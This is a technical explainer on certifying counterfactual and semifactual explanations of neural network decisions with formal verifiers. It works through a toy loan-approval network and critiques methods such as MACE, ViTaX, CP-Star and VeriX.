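The definition of the box lets every feature vary by δ, including those that cannot vary in reality. If the loan applicant's debt were certain to stay at 0.40, only income could deviate, and the radius around (0.53, 0.40) would be 0.16/2 = 0.08 instead of 0.0533. A certificate should therefore specify which features it allows to vary. It should also specify the units of δ. With both features scaled to [0,1], a δ of 0.05 lets each one deviate by 5% of its range, which may be a large deviation for one feature and a small one for the other.

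### What a larger radius costs

With debt left at 0.40, the loan applicant can get a larger radius only by aiming for a higher income:

| Target income | Rise from 0.30 | Score | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.0067 |
| 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.0533 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.133 |

Raising the target income from 0.46 to 0.53 makes the required rise 44% larger and the radius eight times as large. Even a small further rise helps a great deal because the first target is so close to the boundary. Up to an income of 0.60, each additional 0.01 adds 0.0067 to the radius. Above 0.60, the second neuron is active and each 0.01 adds only half as much.

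The best direction also changes there. From (0.60, 0.40), either adding 0.10 of income or paying off 0.10 of debt brings the radius to 0.133. Splitting the 0.10 equally between the two, to reach (0.65, 0.35), brings it to 0.15. A program that picks a direction first and then moves along it until the box is large enough would miss this improvement.

How much extra effort a wider certified box is worth depends on the person. Someone with a fixed salary offer can hit a target almost exactly and gains little from a wide box, while a self-employed applicant might aim higher to avoid a second refusal. The network's weights determine how much more effort a larger radius requires, but not whether the applicant would find it worthwhile.

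### Exact nearest counterfactuals

To measure how much distance robustness adds, one needs to know the closest counterfactual without it, which gradient searches only approximate. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which finds this counterfactual to any desired accuracy. MACE translates the network, the distance function and any restrictions on the features into a single logical formula. A satisfiability solver that can handle arithmetic then checks whether a counterfactual exists within distance d of the applicant. MACE bisects on d, as Leofante and Lomuscio's procedure bisects on δ.

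For the loan applicant at (0.30, 0.40), with distance measured by the largest single change, the solver finds counterfactuals within 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, none within 0.0625 or 0.094, and one within 0.109. The nearest counterfactual is at distance 0.10. When the solver finds none, it has proved that none exists, so MACE returns a counterfactual together with a certified lower bound on the distance, which here is 0.094. Ten queries bring the upper and lower bounds within 0.001 of each other.

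Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people from each of three datasets: Adult (census records), Credit (loan repayment) and COMPAS (used in predicting reoffending). For neural networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, they compared it with simply finding the most similar person in the data who got the other decision. When distance was the sum of the changes, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 92% closer on Adult and 85% closer on Credit, but only 3% closer on COMPAS. COMPAS has just seven inputs, so its data probably often contain someone very similar.

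They also measured how restricting the allowed changes affects the distance to the nearest counterfactual. For a random forest trained on the Adult dataset, 20% of the nearest counterfactuals required a change of age. When they ruled this out, the nearest counterfactuals for those people were on average twice as far away, even without a robustness requirement.

MACE is slow. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) reports that its solver might never finish, even on a network of 20 neurons. The paper's successor to MACE uses the mixed-integer encoding, with a switch for each ReLU, and exploits the fact that neurons are more often stable on a small region. It starts with a very small distance, computes bounds on every neuron for that region alone, searches the region for a counterfactual, and doubles the distance if it finds none.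 Once it finds one, it bisects the last distance interval. A second version skips the doubling and uses the solver to minimise the distance directly.

On networks with two layers of ten neurons, the successor was much faster than MACE. The version that minimises distance directly was faster than DiCE, a widely used gradient method, and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE found no counterfactual for 2 of 500 people in the Adult dataset. As networks grew, the exact method's running time rose faster than DiCE's on the two larger datasets. On larger networks, rounding errors in the solver also caused it to miss some counterfactuals or return ones that were not the nearest. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest using the two versions to check each other.

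However, a more exact search gives worse advice to someone who will follow it only roughly. The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so the radius of the certified region shrinks towards zero as the search gets closer to it. For the loan applicant, an income target of 0.451 is within 0.001 of the minimum and has a radius of 0.0007.

### Putting the radius into the search

The bank would ideally ask for the nearest target whose whole box gets approval. Write f for the network's score, measured so that approval begins at zero, and u for a deviation from the target. The problem is then

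find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′ + u) ≥ 0 for every u with |uᵢ| ≤ δ in every feature i

This problem combines the two questions from the start of this section, since it requires a target around which every input is approved. It has infinitely many constraints, one for each deviation. For a linear score, these constraints reduce to one because the worst deviation is the same for every target, but in a network the worst deviation can change with the target.

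*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem by alternating between two smaller ones. The master problem is to find the nearest target that gets approval under a short list of deviations, which at first contains only "no deviation". The adversarial problem is to find the deviation that lowers that target's score most. If the score falls below zero, the program adds this deviation to the list and solves the master problem again; otherwise it stops.

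For the loan applicant, with δ = 0.05 and distance measured as the sum of the changes, this takes two rounds:

| Round | Deviations on the list | Nearest target | Worst deviation | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0.45, 0.40) | income −0.05, debt +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 2 | income −0.05, debt +0.05 | (0.525, 0.40) | income −0.05, debt +0.05 | 0 |

A score of exactly zero counts as a refusal, so the bank should advise an income slightly above 0.525. The hand-picked target of 0.53 was therefore close to the lowest one with a radius of 0.05. The applicant can choose any income between about 0.475 and 0.575, combined with any debt between 0.35 and 0.45, and still be approved. Maragno and colleagues favour boxes because each feature gets its own interval and the person can choose within each one independently.

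Every master problem leaves out some of the constraints, so its solution is at least as close as any fully robust target. When solving the adversarial problem reveals no violation, that solution satisfies all the constraints and is therefore the nearest robust target. The distance never decreases from round to round because each round adds constraints, although the radius may go up and down.

Maragno and colleagues apply a 2009 theorem by Mutapcic and Boyd to show that the process ends after finitely many rounds if the inputs are bounded and the score is Lipschitz continuous. Lipschitz continuity means that the score cannot change by more than some constant times the change in the input. Every ReLU network has such a constant. In the loan network it is 3, with the change in the input measured by the largest change in any feature.

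With decision trees, the search may never find a robust target, because their scores jump. Maragno and colleagues give an example in which they replace the network with a rule that accepts any point whose second coordinate is at most 1/2. Deviations can be as large as 1, so a robust target needs a second coordinate of at most −1/2. But all rejected points have the same score, so the adversarial problem may return one that is only just rejected. The targets then move by ever smaller steps, from 0 to −1/4 to −5/16, and approach −1/3 without ever becoming robust. For trees, they replace the score with a continuous one that falls as a point moves deeper into a rejected region.

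The theorem doesn't fully certify the final box because it allows a small tolerance. The box may contain inputs whose score falls short of the threshold by up to that amount, which was one ten-millionth in the experiments. A bank could close this gap by requiring a slightly higher score during the search, or by checking the finished box with a sound verifier.

### How long the search takes

Maragno and colleagues ran their method on a laptop-class processor for 20 inputs from each of three datasets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. These are the average times for neural networks with δ = 0.05, counting only the searches that finished:

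| Neurons in each hidden layer | Banknotes (4 features) | Diabetes (8 features) | Ionosphere (34 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 50 | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 19 s, 1 unfinished |
| 100 | 1.8 s | 5.9 s | 290 s, 10 unfinished |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 230 s, 10 unfinished |

In the researchers' tests, neural networks with the same 100-neuron architecture took under two seconds with four features but failed to finish in half of the runs with 34. This fits poorly with their conclusion that running time depends mainly on the complexity of the model rather than the number of features, though that may be right for the tree models they tested. More features allow more ways to deviate, but the datasets also differ in other respects.

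A search that runs out of time still leaves the targets from earlier rounds, each with a distance and a radius, but their usefulness varies. In the unfinished Ionosphere searches, the best radius averaged 0.039 for the three-layer network, not far below the 0.05 requested, but 0.000 for the network with 100 neurons.

Solving the master problem takes most of the time. Each deviation on the list adds another copy of the network to the mixed-integer program, with its own switches, so the program grows every round. When Maragno and colleagues timed both problems on an ensemble of 100 trees, the adversarial problem stayed quick to solve, while the time for the master problem rose exponentially with the number of rounds. The method is practical for neural networks at this scale because the searches that finished averaged no more than five rounds.

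They also compared it with a gradient method that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed in 2021, using ten inputs for each of four networks. When they required a radius of 0.2 in straight-line distance, the gradient method achieved it for 0% to 40% of inputs, depending on the network, and the new method for 80% to 100%. At a radius of 0.1, the gradient method succeeded for 50% to 80% of inputs and the new method for all of them. On one Ionosphere network, a tenth of the gradient method's answers weren't counterfactuals. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and one would expect it because only the new method checks the whole region.

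### Treating the noise as random

A certificate treats all deviations inside the box alike, however unlikely they are. Maragno and colleagues describe a 2022 alternative by Pawelczyk and colleagues that models a person's deviations as random. It defines the recourse invalidation rate as the share of attempts that fail to get the new decision, and uses gradients to search for a target whose rate stays below a chosen limit.

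The loan network shows how the two approaches compare. Suppose that income and debt each miss their targets by independent, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02:

| Target income (debt 0.40) | Rise | Certified radius | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.0067 | 33% |
| 0.487 | 0.187 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.04% |

A bank willing to see one applicant in 20 refused could ask for a rise of 0.187. Requiring a certified radius of 0.05 increases the rise to 0.225 and makes refusal very rare. The box contains about 97.5% of the possible outcomes, and the network also approves nearly all of those outside it, because most large misses are in a harmless direction. If the noise looks like this, certification requires a larger rise than many applicants need.

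The noise is hard to model because people may deviate on purpose, and mostly in one direction. In an interview with SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, Leofante gives the example of someone who deliberately overshoots a salary target, assuming that more is better, and is refused again. A model of small, symmetric errors would underestimate the chance of that. A certificate does not depend on how likely each deviation is, but it covers only deviations up to a set size, so an applicant who goes past that limit has no guarantee.

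Maragno and colleagues also point out that the 2022 method is a heuristic, so it may not find the nearest target that meets the limit. They add that it needs gradients, so it can't be used with decision trees. For a small network, a bank could combine the approaches by choosing δ from records of how far past applicants missed their targets, then searching for the nearest target with that radius.

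Virgolin and Fracaros, whose approach Maragno and colleagues also describe, instead look for targets from which a setback would take little effort to repair. The loan applicant who aimed for (0.46, 0.40) and ended up at (0.41, 0.45) would need slightly more than another 0.065 of income to get approval. Someone who can reapply next month may prefer that risk to a larger raise now. If the applicant has only one chance to apply, ease of repair is irrelevant, and the extra effort to reach a wider certified region makes more sense.

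## Certifying that a decision stands even if the input changes

The bank may also want to certify a refusal. If the applicant asks whether a modest raise would have changed the decision, answering "no" makes a claim about many possible incomes, so a single altered input is again weak evidence. Researchers have certified semifactuals in two forms. One is an altered input with a box around it in which the decision stays the same. The other is a set of features that can all change at once, each by up to ε, without changing the decision, as long as the remaining features stay fixed.

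### An altered input and the box around it

For a semifactual, the robustness condition of Leofante and Lomuscio requires the network to keep its original decision throughout the box. An example is the statement "even if income rose to 0.40, the network would refuse". At (0.40, 0.40) the score is −0.10. The worst deviation now raises income by δ and lowers debt by δ, which adds 3δ to the score. The score therefore reaches zero at δ = 0.10/3, or about 0.033. A score of zero is still a refusal, so the network refuses everyone in the box with this δ.

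A counterfactual usually becomes more robust as it moves farther from the applicant. A semifactual becomes less robust, because it is moving towards the decision boundary:

| Altered income (debt 0.40) | Rise from 0.30 | Score | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.067 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.033 |
| 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.0067 |

The applicant's own data have a radius of 0.10, so finding some robust semifactual is trivial. The useful task is to find a distant one. The bank could choose δ in advance and look for the largest rise in income that still leaves a box of that size. For δ = 0.02, that is a rise to 0.42.

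The box around (0.40, 0.40) covers incomes from about 0.367 to 0.433, so the certificate does not apply to an income of 0.35. The region has to extend from the original input to the altered one to cover every smaller raise.

### Traffic signs in different light

Leofante and Lomuscio's second case study certifies a region of this kind. They trained a convolutional network on GTSRB, a dataset of photographs of German traffic signs in varied light and weather. The user proposes a range of contrast and a range of brightness, and a verifier checks whether the network keeps its classification for every combination within them. If it does, the user can move sliders for contrast and brightness to generate altered photographs. Each position gives a semifactual, such as "even if the photograph were this much darker, the network would recognise the sign", and a single proof covers them all. If the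 check fails, the verifier gives example conditions under which the network gets the sign wrong.

The choice of region makes certification practical. A common model of lighting changes multiplies every pixel value by α and adds β, so only two numbers vary, however many pixels the photograph has. A box that allowed the same darkening would let each pixel change independently, so it would contain a vast number of images that no change in lighting could produce, probably including adversarial examples. The narrower region excludes these, but it also excludes a shadow across half the sign. The extended abstract does not give the widths of the certified ranges, so it is hard to judge how much real variation they would cover.

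### Features that may move together

Wang and colleagues object that a certificate against any change of decision is limited by the nearest decision boundary, even if crossing it would be harmless. In their example, a network recognises a stop sign, and the nearest boundary leads to "no passing", but the dangerous mistake would be "60 km/h". With their method, ViTaX (Verified and Targeted Explanations), the user names the rival class that matters. ViTaX then looks for a set of features that can all change by up to ε without the rival scoring higher than the original class.

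Write l_y for the lowest value that the original class's logit can take under these changes, and u_t for the highest value that the rival's logit can take. The condition is

l_y > u_t

ViTaX finds a set that satisfies it in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the rival's logit at the original input. This measures how strongly a small change in each feature affects that logit. Rank the features by the size of the effect, largest first.
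2. Bisect on the number of features taken from the top of the ranking. If a set passes the check, try a longer one; if it fails, try a shorter one.
3. For each check, run a reachability analysis. A verifier computes a set containing every output that the network can produce when the chosen features vary, and reads off a range for each logit.

Bisection works because if a set of features passes the check, so does every subset of it, since features that are allowed to change can also stay the same. In the paper's illustration with 16 features, the search tries the top 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5, and returns the top 5. For an image with 784 pixels, the search needs about ten checks.

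In the loan example, the rival decision is approval. One can treat s as its logit and give refusal a constant logit of 0. Near the applicant the gradient of s is 2 for income and −1 for debt, so income ranks first. With ε = 0.12, the checks give:

| Features that may change | Highest score | Reached at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | −0.06 | (0.42, 0.40) | certified |
| income and debt | 0.06 | (0.42, 0.28) | not certified |

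ViTaX would return {income}, which means that the network would still refuse even if income changed by up to 0.12 and debt stayed the same. The failed check also yields a counterfactual explanation, (0.42, 0.28).

The gradient determines which features enter the set, and the verifier determines only how many. For a handwritten 4 with 9 as the rival, ViTaX selects the area at the top where extra ink would close the loop. This selection is sensible, but it comes from the gradient ranking, which has no proof behind it. The ranking can also mislead because it uses only the rival's logit, while whether the rival wins depends on the gap between its logit and the original class's. A pixel that mainly lowers the original class's logit may therefore rank too low.

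Considering only the top of the ranking can also make ViTaX miss a true and provable semifactual. With ε = 0.16, the applicant's income could reach 0.46, which the network approves, so {income} fails and ViTaX returns an empty set. The set {debt} would pass easily, because the score is −0.14 even at (0.30, 0.24), but ViTaX doesn't report it because income ranks first.

### How ViTaX compares with other methods

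Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison on 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The networks were small. The MNIST network had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and the GTSRB network had a single convolutional layer and 85% accuracy.

The researchers compared ViTaX with five other methods. VeriX is a formal method that finds features to hold fixed so that changes of up to ε in all the others cannot alter the decision. The researchers also adapted LIME and Anchors, two popular explanation methods based on sampling, to find a small set of features that, when held fixed, preserves the decision with high probability. TSA and Prototype look for altered inputs without a proof. TSA pushes the image towards the rival class while trying to keep the original decision, and Prototype picks an existing image of the original class that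 lies close to the rival.

Fidelity measures how far the worst allowed change to the chosen features raises the rival's logit, relative to the original class's logit, with a penalty if a third class ends up above the rival. Stability comes from a sampling test that holds the chosen features fixed and replaces all the others with values from images of the rival class. It is the share of 500 trials in which the network does not switch to the rival. Each cell gives the result for MNIST and then for GTSRB:

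| Method | Pixels in the set | Fidelity | Stability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (adapted) | 44 / 47 | 0.09 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 3.4 / 4.7 |
| Anchors (adapted) | 42 / 75 | 0.11 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.56 | 4.1 / 8.7 |
| TSA | 514 / 621 | 0.52 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Prototype | 214 / 783 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 1.00 | under 0.01 |
| VeriX | 472 / 765 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 700 / 1,536 |
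| ViTaX | 121 / 31 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.70 | 12 / 47 |

ViTaX is much faster than VeriX because it makes about ten queries in total, while VeriX makes roughly one per pixel. Dividing their MNIST times by these query counts gives about one second per query for both.

ViTaX also has the highest fidelity on both datasets. The "over 30%" improvement in the paper's abstract fits the results on GTSRB, where ViTaX scored 0.78 and Anchors 0.57. On MNIST, TSA scored within 8% of ViTaX. But the fidelity test suits ViTaX because it changes the features each method chooses, whereas VeriX, LIME and Anchors choose features to hold fixed.

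The stability test keeps the features in ViTaX's set fixed and changes the others, whereas ViTaX's certificate covers changes to the features in the set while the others stay fixed. The certificate therefore does not predict the test's result. In the loan example, ViTaX certifies {income}. Keeping income at 0.30 but replacing debt with another applicant's value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.05, and the network approves. The test also favours large sets. Prototype is perfectly stable on GTSRB because its sets contain an average of 783 of the 784 pixels in each image, which leaves almost nothing to replace.

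The set sizes are not comparable either. On MNIST, VeriX's 472 pixels must stay fixed, which leaves 312 that can change together without switching the decision to any other digit. ViTaX's 121 pixels can change without switching the decision to one chosen digit. If both methods used the same ε, VeriX proved more on MNIST, although its larger number makes it look worse in the table. On GTSRB, the same subtraction leaves only 19 pixels that can change for VeriX, compared with 31 for ViTaX.

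### A third class can still win

The condition l_y > u_t compares only two classes. Suppose that, under the allowed changes, the original class's logit stays between 5 and 7, the rival's between 2 and 4, and a third class's between 3 and 6. These bounds satisfy the condition, but the third class may still overtake the original one. The condition therefore proves only that the rival cannot become the predicted class, although Wang and colleagues describe their certificate as showing that the original classification persists.

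The ViTaX results include an example of this gap. For a 50 km/h sign with "end of 80 km/h limit" as the rival class, ViTaX certified a set of pixels for which the solver could not rule out "60 km/h". Someone who took the certificate to mean that the network will still classify the sign as 50 km/h could be wrong in a way that affects driving. The problem does not arise when a decision has only two classes, as in the loan example.

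The printed algorithm includes an optional second condition, that the rival's highest logit exceed the highest logit of every third class. Both conditions together would exclude all other classes. Wang and colleagues left the second condition out of their evaluation because it is restrictive when several classes have similar logits. It also undermines the bisection, because a third class's highest logit may exceed the rival's when few features vary and fall below it when more do, so a short set can fail the condition where a longer one would pass.

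A simpler fix is to require l_y to exceed the highest value that any other class's logit can take. This keeps the bisection valid and needs no extra reachability analysis, because the verifier already computes a range for each logit. The user could still name a rival class to rank the features. The certified sets might be smaller, but the statement about them would be true.

### When a weaker proof gets a better score

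ViTaX returns the largest set of features it can certify from the top of the ranking, so a small set means the proof failed early. This can happen because the network's decision is fragile, because the ranking puts influential features first, or because the verifier's bounds are loose. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat smaller sets as better explanations.

The results for pairs of digits suggest that fragility has a real effect. For images of a 4, the average set contained 9.6% of the pixels when the rival was 9, and between 15% and 18% when it was another digit. For images of a 5, the sets were smallest when the rival was 3, at 6.3%. These pairs look alike to people too, so the size of the set is some guide to how well the network tells two classes apart, with a larger set suggesting that it separates them better.

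When the researchers replaced the gradient ranking with a random order, the sets grew, which they counted as worse. A random order admits many unimportant pixels before it reaches the ones that make the proof fail. Suppose the loan network had a third input, the number of pets, with no effect on the score. At ε = 0.12, the gradient ranking would still give {income}, while an order that starts with pets would give {pets, income}. The larger set is a stronger certificate, but it clutters the explanation with an irrelevant input.

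A loose verifier makes sets smaller without making them more informative. ViTaX uses NNV, a verifier that represents possible outputs as star sets, which are shapes described by linear constraints. VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, part of the tool's documentation, explains the main options. Exact Star splits the set at every unstable ReLU, which makes it sound and complete but slow. Approx Star encloses everything in one larger set, so it is sound but sometimes returns "unknown". Relax Star allows still looser bounds. ViTaX treats "unknown" as a failure and shortens the set. On a small MNIST network the results were:

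| Option | Average set (pixels) | Fidelity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Star | 129.7 | 0.220 | 30.7 |
| Approx Star | 111.5 | 0.218 | 2.0 |
| Relax Star, 75% | 109.9 | 0.217 | 2.0 |
| CP-Star | 130.3 | 0.211 | 52.2 |

Approx Star certified about 18 fewer pixels than Exact Star, or 14%, on the same network. Its explanations score better on the paper's measure even though it proved less, and the loss barely affects fidelity. Approx Star is still a reasonable choice because it is 15 times faster and its certificates are valid, but that speed comes with smaller certified sets.

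For the same reason, an empty set may also result from loose bounds, although Wang and colleagues write that it arises only from non-robustness. Even an exact set of outputs can lead to a false alarm once the program reduces it to one range per logit. If the original class's logit is 5 + a and the rival's is 3 + a, with a between 0 and 3, the ranges 5 to 8 and 3 to 6 overlap, even though the original class leads by 2 at every input. The separate ranges lose the fact that both logits depend on the same a. The loan query could not be settled with interval bounds because of the same kind of loss.

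### CP-Star gives a probability, not a proof

For larger networks, Wang and colleagues switched to CP-Star, another option in NNV. They tested five networks with 10,738 to 693,802 parameters, on ten MNIST images each. Every explanation took about a minute. For one convolutional network and changes of about 0.10 per pixel, the sets contained 476 of the 784 pixels on average. They call these explanations "formally grounded", and their overview of methods describes ViTaX's guarantee as deterministic, which is wrong for the CP-Star results.

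CP-Star comes from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ViTaX paper. It uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses a random sample to predict a range for future draws. In its simplest form, the program draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on each, and records how far the outputs lie from a central point. It then uses one of the largest distances to set the size of the predicted output set. With 8,000 samples and the second-largest distance, one can be 99.7% confident that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way will give outputs inside the set.

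Up to one input in a thousand may therefore fall outside it. Hashemi and colleagues state that their approach gives no deterministic guarantee. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* explains that the method verifies a property with high probability under a chosen distribution, not for all possible changes.

The loan network shows how a probabilistic statement can be true while the semifactual is false. If income and debt can each change by up to 0.11, the box of possible inputs has a corner at (0.41, 0.29) where the score is 0.03 and the network approves the loan. The approved region around that corner makes up only about 0.5% of the box. The probabilistic statement "at least 99% of these changes leave the refusal standing" is therefore true, but the semifactual "even if income and debt both changed by up to 0.11, the network would refuse" is false.

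The difference between worst-case and random changes can be much larger when many features vary. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 pixel values, and each pixel can change by up to ε. In the worst case, the score rises by 100ε. If the changes are random, independent and spread evenly over the allowed range, the score rises by less than about 18ε in 99.9% of cases. A guarantee about random noise may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who pushes every pixel in the most damaging direction.

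One version of the method, described in VeriVITAL, reduces this problem. It trains a small substitute network, computes that network's worst-case outputs deterministically, and widens the result by a sampled bound on how far the substitute's outputs differ from the original network's. The result fully covers the substitute's worst case, and only the bound on the difference is statistical.

In the comparison above, CP-Star's sets averaged 130.3 pixels, slightly more than Exact Star's 129.7. Exact Star returns the largest set that meets the condition, so if both ran on the same images and rankings, CP-Star accepted at least one set that does not meet it. For the larger networks there is no exact result to compare with. Wang and colleagues also used both Approx Star and CP-Star without saying which one produced the main comparison. Judging by the running time, it was probably Approx Star for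 MNIST, but it could be either for GTSRB.

A probabilistic guarantee may be enough for an engineer who worries about sensor noise and knows its distribution, but it is not a proof like the one a sound verifier gives. A network's size alone does not rule out such a proof, since De Palma and colleagues obtained worst-case explanations for a large network.

### Which semifactual is worth giving

Many certified semifactuals may hold for the same decision, and some imply others. If the network would refuse even if income changed by up to 0.15, it would also refuse for changes of up to 0.12, and for an income of exactly 0.40. Other things being equal, it makes sense to give the strongest statement. But a strong statement can still be useless to the applicant. For example, "Even if debt rose to 0.90, the network would refuse" is true and covers a large change in one feature, but nobody expects more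 debt to help.

In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane set out criteria that rule out this example. A semifactual should convince people even though it surprises them, for instance because they expected the change to alter the outcome. Accepting it should change their view of the feature's role in the decision. Aryal and Keane doubt that any existing method meets all of their criteria. Artelt and colleagues note that making the largest possible change conflicts with altering the fewest features, and they describe a filter that rejects implausible inputs.

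Two semifactuals for the loan applicant show how much the choice of feature matters:

| Altered input | Change | Score | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.40) | income rises by a third | −0.10 | 0.033 |
| (0.30, 0.20) | debt falls by half | −0.10 | 0.033 |

A verifier cannot distinguish the two semifactuals by score or radius. By Aryal and Keane's criteria, the second, about paying off half the debt, is probably better because many applicants would expect that change to make a difference. They learn from it that debt was not the main obstacle.

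Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, ask whether using counterfactuals as guides produces the best semifactuals. In the loan example, a search guided by the counterfactual at (0.46, 0.40) would move along the income axis and never reach the semifactual about debt. The income semifactual is not a recommendation on its own, but *Even if* (2022) describes how such a semifactual can explain the counterfactual. If the bank recommends an income of 0.53, the statement "even if income rose to 0.40, the network would refuse" helps the applicant see why a smaller raise is not enough.

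When a decision is favourable, a semifactual can show how much a person could change without losing it. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a job applicant whom a model would hire even if they asked for remote work and a salary of at least $5,000, or for remote work and part-time hours. Neither statement implies the other, and the better one depends on what the applicant wants. Similarly, the loan network approves someone at (0.60, 0.40) and would still do so if their income fell by 0.14, which would interest a borrower thinking of working fewer hours.

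ViTaX helps users choose among semifactuals by letting them say which mistake they care about. Its sets are harder to put into words, because "even if these 121 pixels each changed by up to ε" does not describe one key feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing ε takes expertise in the application, and they call for studies with expert users. The traffic-sign sliders alter nearly every pixel in the photograph, yet people can understand the result as a single change, "even if it were darker". For images, it therefore makes more sense to count the changes a person would notice than the pixels that differ.

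## Proving which features can vary and which must stay fixed

ViTaX returns features that may change, and it guarantees that the decision will not switch to one named class. A robust feature explanation lists the features that must stay fixed. While they keep their original values, changing all the others by up to ε cannot switch the decision to any other class. For the loan applicant, the explanation could be that as long as income stays at 0.30, the network will refuse the loan even if debt changes by up to 0.12.

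### Fixed features and free features

Write A for the set of fixed features, x for the original input and M for the network. A is a robust feature explanation if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i

The full set of features is always a robust feature explanation, because fixing every feature leaves nothing that can change. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature from it breaks the guarantee that the decision stays the same. Some papers call a minimal explanation "optimal", although a different explanation may have fewer features. Logicians call a minimal explanation an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason, usually with no limit ε on how much the other features can change.

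A minimal explanation fixes a set A of features and leaves the rest free. The certificate for the free features is a semifactual, because it shows that the decision would stay the same even if they all changed by up to ε. For each feature in A, there is also an input that differs in that feature, and perhaps in some free ones, and gets a different decision. This input is a counterfactual explanation, and it proves that the feature must stay in A.

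### The deletion loop

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, compute minimal explanations by querying a verifier about one feature at a time. Their program, VeriX, starts with no free features and goes through the whole list:

1. Take the next feature. Ask the verifier whether the decision stays the same when this feature and all the free ones change by up to ε, with everything else fixed.
2. If the verifier proves it, add the feature to the free ones.
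3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, put the feature into the explanation and save the counterexample as its counterfactual.

One pass is enough because the set of free features only grows, so a counterexample that blocks a feature early on still blocks it at the end. The saved counterfactuals are all different. Each one must change the feature under test, because the verifier has already proved that the free features alone cannot alter the decision, and it leaves every other feature of the explanation at its original value. An explanation with 180 features therefore comes with 180 distinct counterfactuals without extra computation.

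The guarantee needs only a sound verifier, while minimality also needs a complete one. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest that a suitable ε can keep the counterfactuals within the range of real data, but that seems optimistic for images, given how close adversarial examples can be to the original inputs.

### Two minimal explanations for one refusal

The ViTaX checks at ε = 0.12 already showed that the loan network still refuses the applicant if only income changes, but approves them at (0.42, 0.28) if debt changes too. Changing only debt also leaves the refusal standing, with a score of at most −0.18. The deletion loop can therefore end in two ways:

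| Order of testing | First query | Second query | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, then income | debt free: proved | debt and income free: counterexample | {income} |
| income, then debt | income free: proved | income and debt free: counterexample | {debt} |

Both explanations are correct and minimal, and neither is smaller than the other. A bank that sent the applicant only {income} would be giving a true explanation, but the applicant might conclude that debt had nothing to do with the refusal. Wu, Wu and Barrett call the free features "irrelevant", which encourages this mistake. Debt is free in the explanation {income}, but the accompanying counterfactual, (0.42, 0.28), includes a fall in debt.

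The example also shows why the loop must keep a feature free in later queries once it has freed it. Income and debt each pass when tested alone, but freeing both makes an approval possible. A program cannot test all the features separately and then free every one that passes, because two features may be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical" (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, *FAME*, 2026).

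### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Call a set of features a flip set if changing only those features, each by up to ε, can reverse the decision. A flip set is minimal if no smaller part of it can do so. The literature calls minimal flip sets contrastive explanations. In the loan network, they change with ε, and so do the minimal robust feature explanations:

| ε | Minimal flip sets | Minimal explanations |
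|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | none | the empty set |
| above 0.10, up to 0.15 | {income, debt} | {income}; {debt} |
| above 0.15, up to 0.30 | {income} | {income} |
| above 0.30 | {income}; {debt} | {income, debt} |

Each of the last two columns determines the other. The minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal flip set, and vice versa. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this for changes limited by ε. Earlier work had proved it for unlimited changes, building on Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis.

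If an explanation contained no feature from some flip set, every feature in that flip set would be free, and changing them could reverse the decision, which contradicts the explanation's guarantee. Conversely, if a set contains a feature from every flip set, the free features never include a complete flip set, so changing them cannot reverse the decision. The minimal sets also match, because a feature can be removed without losing the guarantee exactly when the remaining features still include one from every flip set.

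Ignatiev and colleagues give a rule that approves anyone who has C or who has both A and B. This rule is the mirror image of the loan case at ε = 0.12. For an applicant who has only A, the minimal flip sets are {B} and {C}, and the only minimal explanation for the rejection is that the applicant lacks both B and C.

A set of features that can reverse the decision at one ε can also reverse it at any larger ε. The number of minimal explanations, however, can fall as ε grows. The loan network has two at ε = 0.12 and one at ε = 0.16, which contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's further claim that the number never falls.

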